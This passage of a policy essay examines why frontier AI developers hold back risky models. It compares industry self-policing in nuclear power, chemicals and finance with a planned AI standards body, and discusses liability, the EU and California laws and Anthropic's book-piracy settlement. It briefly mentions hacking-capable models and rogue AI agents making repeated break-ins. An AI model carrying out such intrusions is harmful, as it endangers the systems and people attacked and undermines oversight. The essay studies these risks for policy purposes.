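Neither company seems to have published an estimate of the revenue it gave up. OpenAI probably gave up a smaller share of its revenue, since it could still sell Astra for coding, writing and everything else. If the missing hacking skills would have raised its sales by 2%, the restriction would cost about $1 billion a year on annual sales of $50 billion. Banks and software companies that feared such attacks could easily spend more than that with OpenAI.

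Anthropic withheld a whole model, Mythos Preview, from the public, but its loss may have been modest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. Chips that weren't running Mythos Preview for the public could run other models for paying customers or do research. Anthropic therefore lost only the difference between what those chips would have earned with the new model and what they earned without it. Its revenue still more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, when the restriction began, though it might have grown even faster without the restriction.

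The size of the lead is harder to establish. OpenAI first restricted a model at its own "Critical" level of hacking ability in September, about five months after Anthropic's decision. If Astra was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic led OpenAI in this field by at most about five months. The lead may have been shorter, because OpenAI could have had a comparably skilled model earlier without classifying it as "Critical".

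The lead matters because a rival's release changes both sides of the inequality pC > B. It raises B, the gain from release, and can lower p, because criminals can use the rival's model too and it becomes harder to blame any one developer for an attack. With C = 30, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the expected loss from 15 to 7.5, so the developer releases its model even if the gain stays at 10.

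Some rivals release their models' weights, the files that contain the model, for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of their models. A company that only sells access can refuse a request, watch for abuse or shut off a customer, but once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A closed developer's restriction can then protect the public only until an open model is equally capable. That delay is still useful if software makers use it to fix security flaws.

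Openness could in theory end the race. Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. Real open releases come late, leave much of the research private and reach foreign rivals. They also give criminals the finished model, a danger that Gan's model of lost control does not cover. For hacking skills, an open rival therefore gives a closed developer less reason to hold back, but does not give the industry as a whole a reason to slow down.

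## Developers policing one another

AI companies that don't trust one another to slow down might still agree to inspect one another if they share a reputation. When the public can't tell the firms in an industry apart, an accident at one firm makes all of them lose customers and goodwill, however careful the others were. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a shared reputation also means each firm bears only part of the damage from its own failures.

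Suppose ten companies run chemical plants, and an accident at any plant costs every company $20 million in lost trust. A safety measure costs a company $2 million a year and lowers its own chance of an accident by four percentage points. The measure saves that company an expected $0.8 million (4% of $20 million), so it isn't worth buying, although it saves the ten companies $8 million in total. If all ten adopt it, each pays $2 million, avoids $8 million in expected losses and so gains $6 million. But a company that leaves the work to the other nine gains $7.2 million and pays nothing.

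Each company therefore wants the others to take the measure but would rather not take it itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but here the companies might also pay for enforcement. Suppose it costs $3 million to send an inspector who can make a laggard comply. Each of the other nine companies would save only $0.8 million, so none would pay for the inspector alone. Together they would save $7.2 million, so they would gain by splitting the cost, though each might hope that the rest will pay it.

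A large company may act without waiting for the others. If an accident anywhere cost it $60 million, the measure would save it $2.4 million, and the company would gain even by paying to install the measure at a small competitor's plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, expected companies such as DuPont to behave this way because they have such a large share in the chemical industry's reputation.

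### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. The accident at one company's plant hurt every company with a reactor. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all American plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of what followed, Joseph Rees considers it a surprising success for self-regulation.

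INPO's first source of strength was its inspectors. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much less of the government's inspectors, writes that INPO sent teams to every plant and that many of their members were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. INPO also graded the plants and showed the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering.

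Insurance gave the companies a direct financial stake in one another's plants. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Private insurers offer policies of only $500 million, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). If an accident did $2 billion of damage and 100 reactors shared the remaining $1.5 billion, each would owe $15 million. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership was voluntary in theory, but a company that left would have had trouble staying in business.

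The third source of strength was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally dealt with a weak plant privately, but if the owner ignored it, INPO could go to the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO did so twice, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

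INPO could also pressure a company's leaders. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO told the plant's owner that the company's approach to running the plant had not changed and was unlikely to change. The company's chief executive and president soon left.

INPO's contribution to the industry's improvement is hard to measure because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO kept its inspection reports confidential, which probably made operators more candid but prevented the public from checking its findings. In 1990 two members of Congress asked for an official review of how the NRC and INPO worked together, which GAO published as *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear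 Power Operations* (1991).

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

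The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on certain areas but not to achieve particular results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each set its own target, and a company could in practice comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature. No outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

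Economists had reasons to expect the programme to fail. Dirty companies could join to hide among cleaner ones, and any member could claim credit without doing the work. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as proof that it had been careful. Other scholars expected the programme to work without formal penalties because companies would learn from one another, managers would adopt new values, and executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers.

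King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories have to report their emissions. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and compared plants by

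relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

This kept them from calling a company dirty just because it was large or made a product that is hard to make cleanly. They then combined the plants' scores into a score for each company and compared the companies in Responsible Care (130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996) with the rest.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, as one would expect if companies with the most reputation to lose were the keenest to join. They also polluted more for their size and type of business. After 1990 they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up members' improvement than that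 it had slowed it down.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, and so looked dirtier than they were. The study explains only a small part of the variation in emissions, and it did not measure accidents, which had ruined the industry's reputation.

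In 2002 the industry answered the criticism of Responsible Care by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The 1990s results therefore apply only to the earlier version, which had no sanctions, and don't show how the stricter version performed.

### What separated the two

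Both industries acted because they had lost the public's trust. Nash finds more generally that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Distrust may explain why such programmes start, but not why INPO seems to have worked better than Responsible Care.

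The most obvious difference is in the penalties. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO could lose its insurance or its permission to run the plant, while a chemical company that ignored the codes would probably just be offered help. INPO also sent inspectors to the plants, whereas the chemical association relied on members' reports on their own progress.

The nuclear industry was also smaller, so its members could watch one another more easily. No one could sell nuclear power in the United States without joining, whereas chemical companies could stay outside Responsible Care and still sell chemicals. Rees adds that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set with state regulators, so an operator could teach another to run a plant safely without losing customers to it, and could often recover extra safety spending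 from its customers.

King and Lenox also compare the chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. The fishermen need the fish, so a false report of the catch doesn't help them. The companies wanted a better reputation, which they could get by reducing pollution or by persuading people that they had. Persuasion may be cheaper unless outsiders can tell whether the companies have reduced pollution.

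| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Every US operator | About 180 members, many producers outside | Perhaps a dozen |
| Competition for customers | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checks | Visiting teams from the industry | Each company itself | Mostly the companies and evaluators they choose |
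| Penalty for a laggard | Loss of insurance, report to the regulator | Gentle pressure | None settled |
| Authority in reserve | NRC could close a plant | None enforced the codes | Strong in the EU, weak in Washington |
| Rivals outside the scheme | None in the US market | Non-member producers | Chinese companies and open-weight developers |

### The Forum and the planned authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for AI safety, in 2023. According to Thomas, every major frontier lab except xAI now belongs to it. The Forum coordinates work on managing risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and flaws in their models. But no law gives it authority, companies don't have to join, and no government agency supervises it. The same was true of INPO, but a nuclear operator would have struggled to get insurance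 without belonging to INPO, while xAI sells its models without belonging to the Forum.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He said that most of the money would probably have to come from the industry, because the organisation would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea. (Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).)

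The companies at first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

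According to 李, the provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, though a few members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

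The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Thomas, who wants Congress to create a similar body for AI, explains how it works. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. It spends about $1.3 billion a year, funded by industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules, sets requirements for its board and hears appeals against its decisions.

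Like FINRA, the companies' planned authority would be privately funded, but so far it lacks FINRA's compulsory membership and oversight by a government agency. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers are also undecided. Without such powers, it would have about as much control over a careless member as the chemical association had.

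### Would it work for AI?

The small number of companies is an advantage. With perhaps a dozen members, the authority could follow each of them closely and easily name any that fell behind. But each member would be powerful. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic left, the authority would lose much of its funding and one of the developers it most needed to inspect.

It is less clear that AI developers share a reputation. Bhardwaj, in Live Science, argues that they are hostages of one another, as the nuclear companies were, and that repeated break-ins by rogue agents could tarnish all of them. But people can switch chatbots, which they couldn't do with their electricity supplier in 1979. Some switched from ChatGPT to Claude during the dispute over military use, and businesses moved much of their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

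In the earlier example, suppose that each of the other nine companies loses $20 million in trust after an accident but gains $15 million from customers who leave the company at fault. Each now loses only $5 million. Making a laggard adopt the safety measure is worth $0.2 million to each, or $1.8 million to all nine, so a $3 million inspection is no longer worth its cost. However, the company at fault would lose the $20 million in trust and another $135 million in customers. The measure saves it 0.04 × $155 million = $6.2 million, so it will pay $2 million for the measure without an inspector.

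When customers know which company to blame for a harm, competition can take the place of mutual policing. Developers most need to police one another over harms that customers can't trace to a company, or that are so large that people would turn against AI altogether. A disaster that large could make public support collapse for every developer, as it did for nuclear power after Three Mile Island. But the industry, like the nuclear companies, might see the need for strong inspections only afterward.

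Lapses are also harder to see at an AI developer than at a reactor, where an inspector can walk through the control room. The evidence of an AI failure may sit in millions of private records. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at a lab that tests models for the big developers, told the Associated Press that the companies tend to design their own audits and then hire outsiders to do them. He said it was unclear how much the evaluators would get to see (聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭倡業界自律 專家指安全規範恐成大公司護城河*). The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

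If developers inspected one another, as nuclear plant operators do through INPO, the inspectors would have the expertise they need. But an Anthropic engineer who spent a week examining OpenAI's training runs would learn things worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. Developers could instead lend staff to a central body and bar them from competing work at their former and future employers, but that would be hard to enforce because people in the field change jobs so often.

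Expulsion would have to deprive a member of something valuable. Nuclear plants need insurance, but the authority can't yet withhold anything comparable from developers. An expelled company would lose little except the right to call itself a member, though this could change if banks or cloud providers refused to deal with any developer that lacked the authority's certificate.

A public authority could also make membership matter. The European Commission can already order a model off the market as a last resort. Australia announced on 10 November that it would create a regulator for frontier AI companies, with powers to require independent evaluations and impose significant penalties. It has not published a bill (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the leading developers would need to be watched from Washington, but no agency there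 has the NRC's power to close a dangerous operation. The planned authority could tell CAISI that a member was hiding a failure, but CAISI couldn't shut down the member's model.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on competition from foreign and open-weight models. AI companies have to worry that customers will switch to these rivals, whereas an American electricity company never had to worry that its customers would buy from an uninspected reactor in China. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If the authority's rules delayed its members' models by six months, customers could meanwhile download an open-weight model at least as good.

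Meta and most open-weight developers would not face evaluation at first, 李 reports, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. International agreements have similar gaps. In November Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and seven other companies signed a "Paris call" that commits them to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

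### The public or the incumbents?

Critics suspect that the large developers want safety standards to keep smaller competitors out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris call, but he objects to who gets to write the standards. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, likewise told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

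The timing adds to the suspicion. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, pointed out that the American companies called for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks they are worried about both safety and their business. If so, their sincerity about safety doesn't settle whether a particular standard is good for the public, since a sincere company can still write a rule that happens to suit its business.

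Standards can favour large companies simply because they cost money to meet. A $20 million evaluation costs 0.04% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says that looking safe also helps large companies win over investors and chip suppliers, which makes it harder for small competitors to grow.

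Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly stop anyone who could afford to build one. He would set the membership threshold by computing power, revenue and research spending, to exempt small newcomers. This answer works if the threshold stays high. But under the companies' plan, the authority would decide which models need evaluation. Its founders could extend expensive tests to cheaper models that threaten their sales, and no public agency could overrule them.

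Other critics expect the authority to be too weak to hurt anyone. Someone who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating an institution that may not solve the problem. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Responsible Care is a better precedent for these critics' concern. Companies outside it were free to compete, and King and Lenox feared that membership made poor performers look respectable.

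The best argument for self-policing is that governments may not be able to police developers alone. Developers often keep the details of a model's training and testing secret, and people who can interpret those details earn far more at a lab than in government. An industry body can pay market salaries and change its tests within weeks when a new model makes the old tests useless. Bhardwaj supports such a body but thinks it would work only if combined with transparency, verification and public authority. King and Lenox reached a similar view about the chemical industry and suggested that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who have no commercial interest in the result and can find out what a company is doing.

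Competition law makes it harder for the companies to impose penalties themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies could probably adopt a common test for dangerous capabilities without much legal trouble, but an agreement to postpone new models, or to cut off a company that refuses to join, looks much more like what a cartel does. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules were one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

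FINRA can discipline competing firms because Congress wrote its role into law and the SEC supervises it. Self-regulation in finance has still gone wrong. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The industry's self-regulator had not stopped them. The SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. An AI authority without a statute would be weaker than FINRA. Its members would risk prosecution if they agreed on strong penalties, and no agency could reform it if they used safety rules to protect their profits.

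## The threat of law and liability

An industry may police itself partly to keep the government from doing so. Some restraint that looks voluntary could therefore be a response to existing laws or the prospect of new ones.

The inequality pC > B leaves out fines and damages. To put them back, let L be what the developer would pay in fines, damages and legal fees, and q the chance that it has to pay. It then refrains if

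pC + qL > B.

With C = 30 and p = 0.5, a developer's expected cost is 15, so it goes ahead for a gain of 20. If it also faces a one-in-five chance of paying 50, its expected cost rises to 25 and it holds back. Outsiders who see only that it held back can't tell which part of the cost was responsible.

### Cleaning up just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that pollute and consumers who could press for a law against it. Campaigning is expensive for the consumers, so they do it only if a law would leave them much better off. Companies can therefore prevent the law by voluntarily cleaning up enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

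Suppose a law would bring consumers cleaner air worth 50 and cost companies 40, and the campaign for it would cost the consumers 20. If the companies do nothing, the consumers gain 30 by campaigning. If the companies voluntarily provide cleaner air worth 30, a law would add only 20, which is what the campaign costs, so the consumers have nothing to gain by campaigning. The first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest, so these might cost the companies 18 instead of 40. The consumers end up with 30 either way, and the companies save 22 plus whatever they would have spent on lobbying.

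In this model, companies deter political opponents by making them better off, whereas a company that wants to keep out a commercial rival usually tries to make entry less profitable, for example by building enough capacity to win a price war. The more cheaply the public can organise, the more the companies have to offer. If the campaign cost 35, cleaner air worth 15 would be enough to prevent it. If it cost more than 50, the companies would do nothing.

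Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. But membership doesn't measure only the legal threat, because people who join such groups may also boycott polluters or refuse to work for them, and the resulting losses belong in C.

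The model also assumes that voluntary measures weaken the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. AI companies that fear legislation therefore have a reason to make their promises jointly, as they did in the White House accord.

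If the threat of law disappears, the restraint it produced should shrink. A factory that has already installed a filter may keep using it, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite a policy or move researchers from safety to other work. Recent events are ambiguous evidence for this prediction. The US federal government turned against AI regulation in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which fits the prediction. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and its legal duties in California and Europe were growing at the time.

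Voluntary restraint can also help create law. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that an industry's best practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases. A court might then hold a developer liable for skipping a precaution that its rivals took. This gives a careful developer a reason to adopt the precaution, since its rivals may have to follow. But the developer may also hesitate, because it may not be able to drop the precaution later.

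### Which came first?

If a company changes its conduct only after officials act, as X did with Grok's image tool, fear of the law is a likely explanation.

Safety frameworks are a harder case. Developers have published them voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while California's SB 53 took effect only in 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules and real cases, reproduces a passage of SB 53 in which legislators acknowledged that frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of these developers reported enough. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the companies covered by the law were "basically already doing these things".

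SB 53 can't have caused developers to publish frameworks before it existed, but the expectation of some law could have. In Maxwell's model, companies always act first, to prevent legislation. Governments were also involved early. Several developers made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve that published frameworks after a government summit in Seoul in 2024. An early change is therefore weaker evidence of motives than a late one.

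Outsiders may also get the order of events wrong, because official action isn't always public. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI paused training after that disclosure, and Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. If the FTC had already sent the two companies questions, they may have been responding partly to a legal threat the public didn't know about.

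*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, finds that staff often cite existing and expected regulation to persuade their employers to pay for responsible-AI work. This argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Some of these staff probably act from conviction and cite the law because it persuades managers who don't share their views. The review covers the AI industry as a whole, so it can't show how often this happens at frontier developers.

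### Does restraint stop at the border?

A second test is whether a company extends a safeguard to countries that don't require it, since a company that acts only from fear of the law has little reason to do so. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. When the service returned in April, OpenAI had added safeguards that closely followed the reach of the law, including an age check for new users in Italy and a form for people in the EU to object to the use of their data for training.

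*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers' policies on severe risks, by contrast, apply identically in all jurisdictions. This is some evidence that fear of any one country's law doesn't explain them, but a developer may also find it cheaper to have one policy and one model for the whole world. In that case, a strict rule in a large market can change the product everywhere. Arbel gives the example of American tax advantages for energy-efficient goods, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign products they wanted to sell in the United States.

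Comparisons between companies from different countries are even harder to interpret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, compared with 14 of the other 25. The Chinese companies may have policies they haven't published. They also have different customers and investors, so any real difference could have causes other than the law.

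### What new duties added

The third test compares conduct before and after a legal duty takes effect. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that authors can enforce their rights. The European Commission could not enforce this duty until a year later.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many of them had released updated models. After enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

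Self-interest and a duty without penalties had not led the largest developers to publish by January, so the prospect of enforcement probably explains why they published later. The lab doesn't say when each summary appeared, and some developers may have published well before August, but they would still have known that fines were coming. The lab found summaries for Anthropic's recent models but none for six older ones, numbered 4.6 or lower, that it thinks also need them.

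Most of the large developers seem to have done the minimum. The lab graded summaries from A+ to F. Every summary it graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, while those from two small European developers, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A+. The lab could not find summaries for 46 models that seemed to need them. Developers have little commercial reason to write better summaries, because few customers would leave ChatGPT over a vague summary of its training data.

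California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic responded with a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Zhu reports that this framework repeats the statute's language on updates almost word for word.

Zhu also checked whether developers began to explain their revisions more fully. In three revisions from before 2026, developers' accounts did not make clear what had changed and in which direction for 60% of the material changes, compared with 67% in five later revisions. There is no sign of improvement, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and language models did much of the coding without an independent human check. Zhu points out that a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing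 each change.

xAI published no account at all of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. SB 53 doesn't define "material", so this doesn't prove that xAI broke the law.

### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic's self-interest gave authors almost no protection when the company was collecting books to train Claude. It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including at least two million in July 2022 from a site called the Pirate Library Mirror, according to Publishers Weekly. The authors had no contract with Anthropic that they could cancel. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* records that Anthropic came to see books as the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company acknowledged using pirated copies to save time and money.

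Suppose that buying and scanning the books would have cost $20 a copy, or $140 million in total. If customers don't care where the books came from, pC is close to zero and only the law can make piracy unprofitable. If L is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic eventually agreed to pay, piracy would save money on average unless the chance of having to pay was above about 9%. The time saved would raise that threshold.

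Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to evidence that Alsup quotes. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get "all the books in the world". Internal records show that the company was already worried about the law before the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it in August 2024. Without those records, the change would look voluntary. Writers had been suing other AI developers since 2023.

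Legal concerns changed how Anthropic acquired new books, but the company kept its pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the author's permission. He also ruled that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use, and that buying a book later did not remove liability for having stolen it.

American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. The settlement covers roughly 482,000 books, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reports that Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. His successor on the case gave final approval the following July. By then, authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the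 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions several appeals.

Customers showed little sign of caring about the piracy, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the quarter in which it settled and the first quarter of 2026. The lawsuit made the piracy expensive, but the effect of the lawsuit on other developers is uncertain because, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, the settlement sets no precedent. Alsup's ruling also does not help an author who objects to training itself, since a developer can buy her book and train on it without her consent.

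### Why companies ask for rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. It is not obvious why a developer would ask for a law if self-interest were enough to make developers careful.

A developer may ask for a law because it would also bind its rivals. A developer that asks for this reason is conceding that self-interest is not enough to make it avoid harm while its rivals remain free to cut corners.

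A developer may want a single national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. The federal government wants a framework that would override state laws and make compliance cheaper. California's SB 53, for example, is a milder version of an earlier bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill in 2024 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

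A national law that requires what a company already does would cost it little, and could save it a great deal by preventing states from imposing stricter requirements. This follows the same reasoning as Maxwell's model, except that the company prevents a strict law by supporting a mild one. Established companies may also want protection from new competitors.

The details of a request can help distinguish these motives. A developer that wants relief from competitive pressure needs inspections and penalties strong enough to stop its rivals from cheating, and has to accept the same for itself. If it mainly wants one standard, it will care most about overriding state laws and may be content with weak duties. If it wants to keep newcomers out, it will favour expensive requirements that apply even to small companies. Supporting a rule that burdens the developer more than its rivals would suggest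 conviction. OpenAI also made its request less than two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when new legislation may have seemed likely anyway, which would have given it a strong reason to help write the law.

### When a weak rule backfires

A law can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. The specialist can then invest more, and the two companies share the revenue.

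Suppose that each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the two companies split equally, and that adding x units costs a company x²/20 million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds 10 units, because the next one would cost it more than the $1 million it would earn. The finished product has 20 units, so each company receives $20 million, spends $5 million, and makes a profit of $15 million.

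Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 18 units of safety. The law reduces safety from 20 units to 18, because the developer can invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 18. The developer then makes $18 million. The specialist spends $16.2 million and makes only $1.8 million, which is still better than giving up the business.

In this example, any minimum between 15 and 20 backfires. Below 15, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above 20, the law increases safety as long as both companies stay in business. Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer. Well-chosen rules for both companies can make both better off. If the law required 20 units from the developer and 40 in the finished product, each company would make $20 million. Neither would invest that much without the law,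 because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result with a model in which one developer serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. The agencies bear the losses from such mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer system, and the developer can bargain for part of that value. In this model, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety whether it applies to the developer or to the agencies. However, strict rules reduce profits and could lead the developer to leave the market. Without any rule, the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

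Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Both models are theoretical, and in both, unsafe systems cost the companies money. They are therefore of little use for understanding the harm to the woman in the fake nude picture, whose suffering doesn't reduce the product's value to the person who bought it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes. Backfiring seems a minor danger for the main laws on frontier AI, because the duties in California, New York and the EU fall on the developer. It would matter more for a law that regulated only the businesses that deploy a model.

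### Penalties for broken promises

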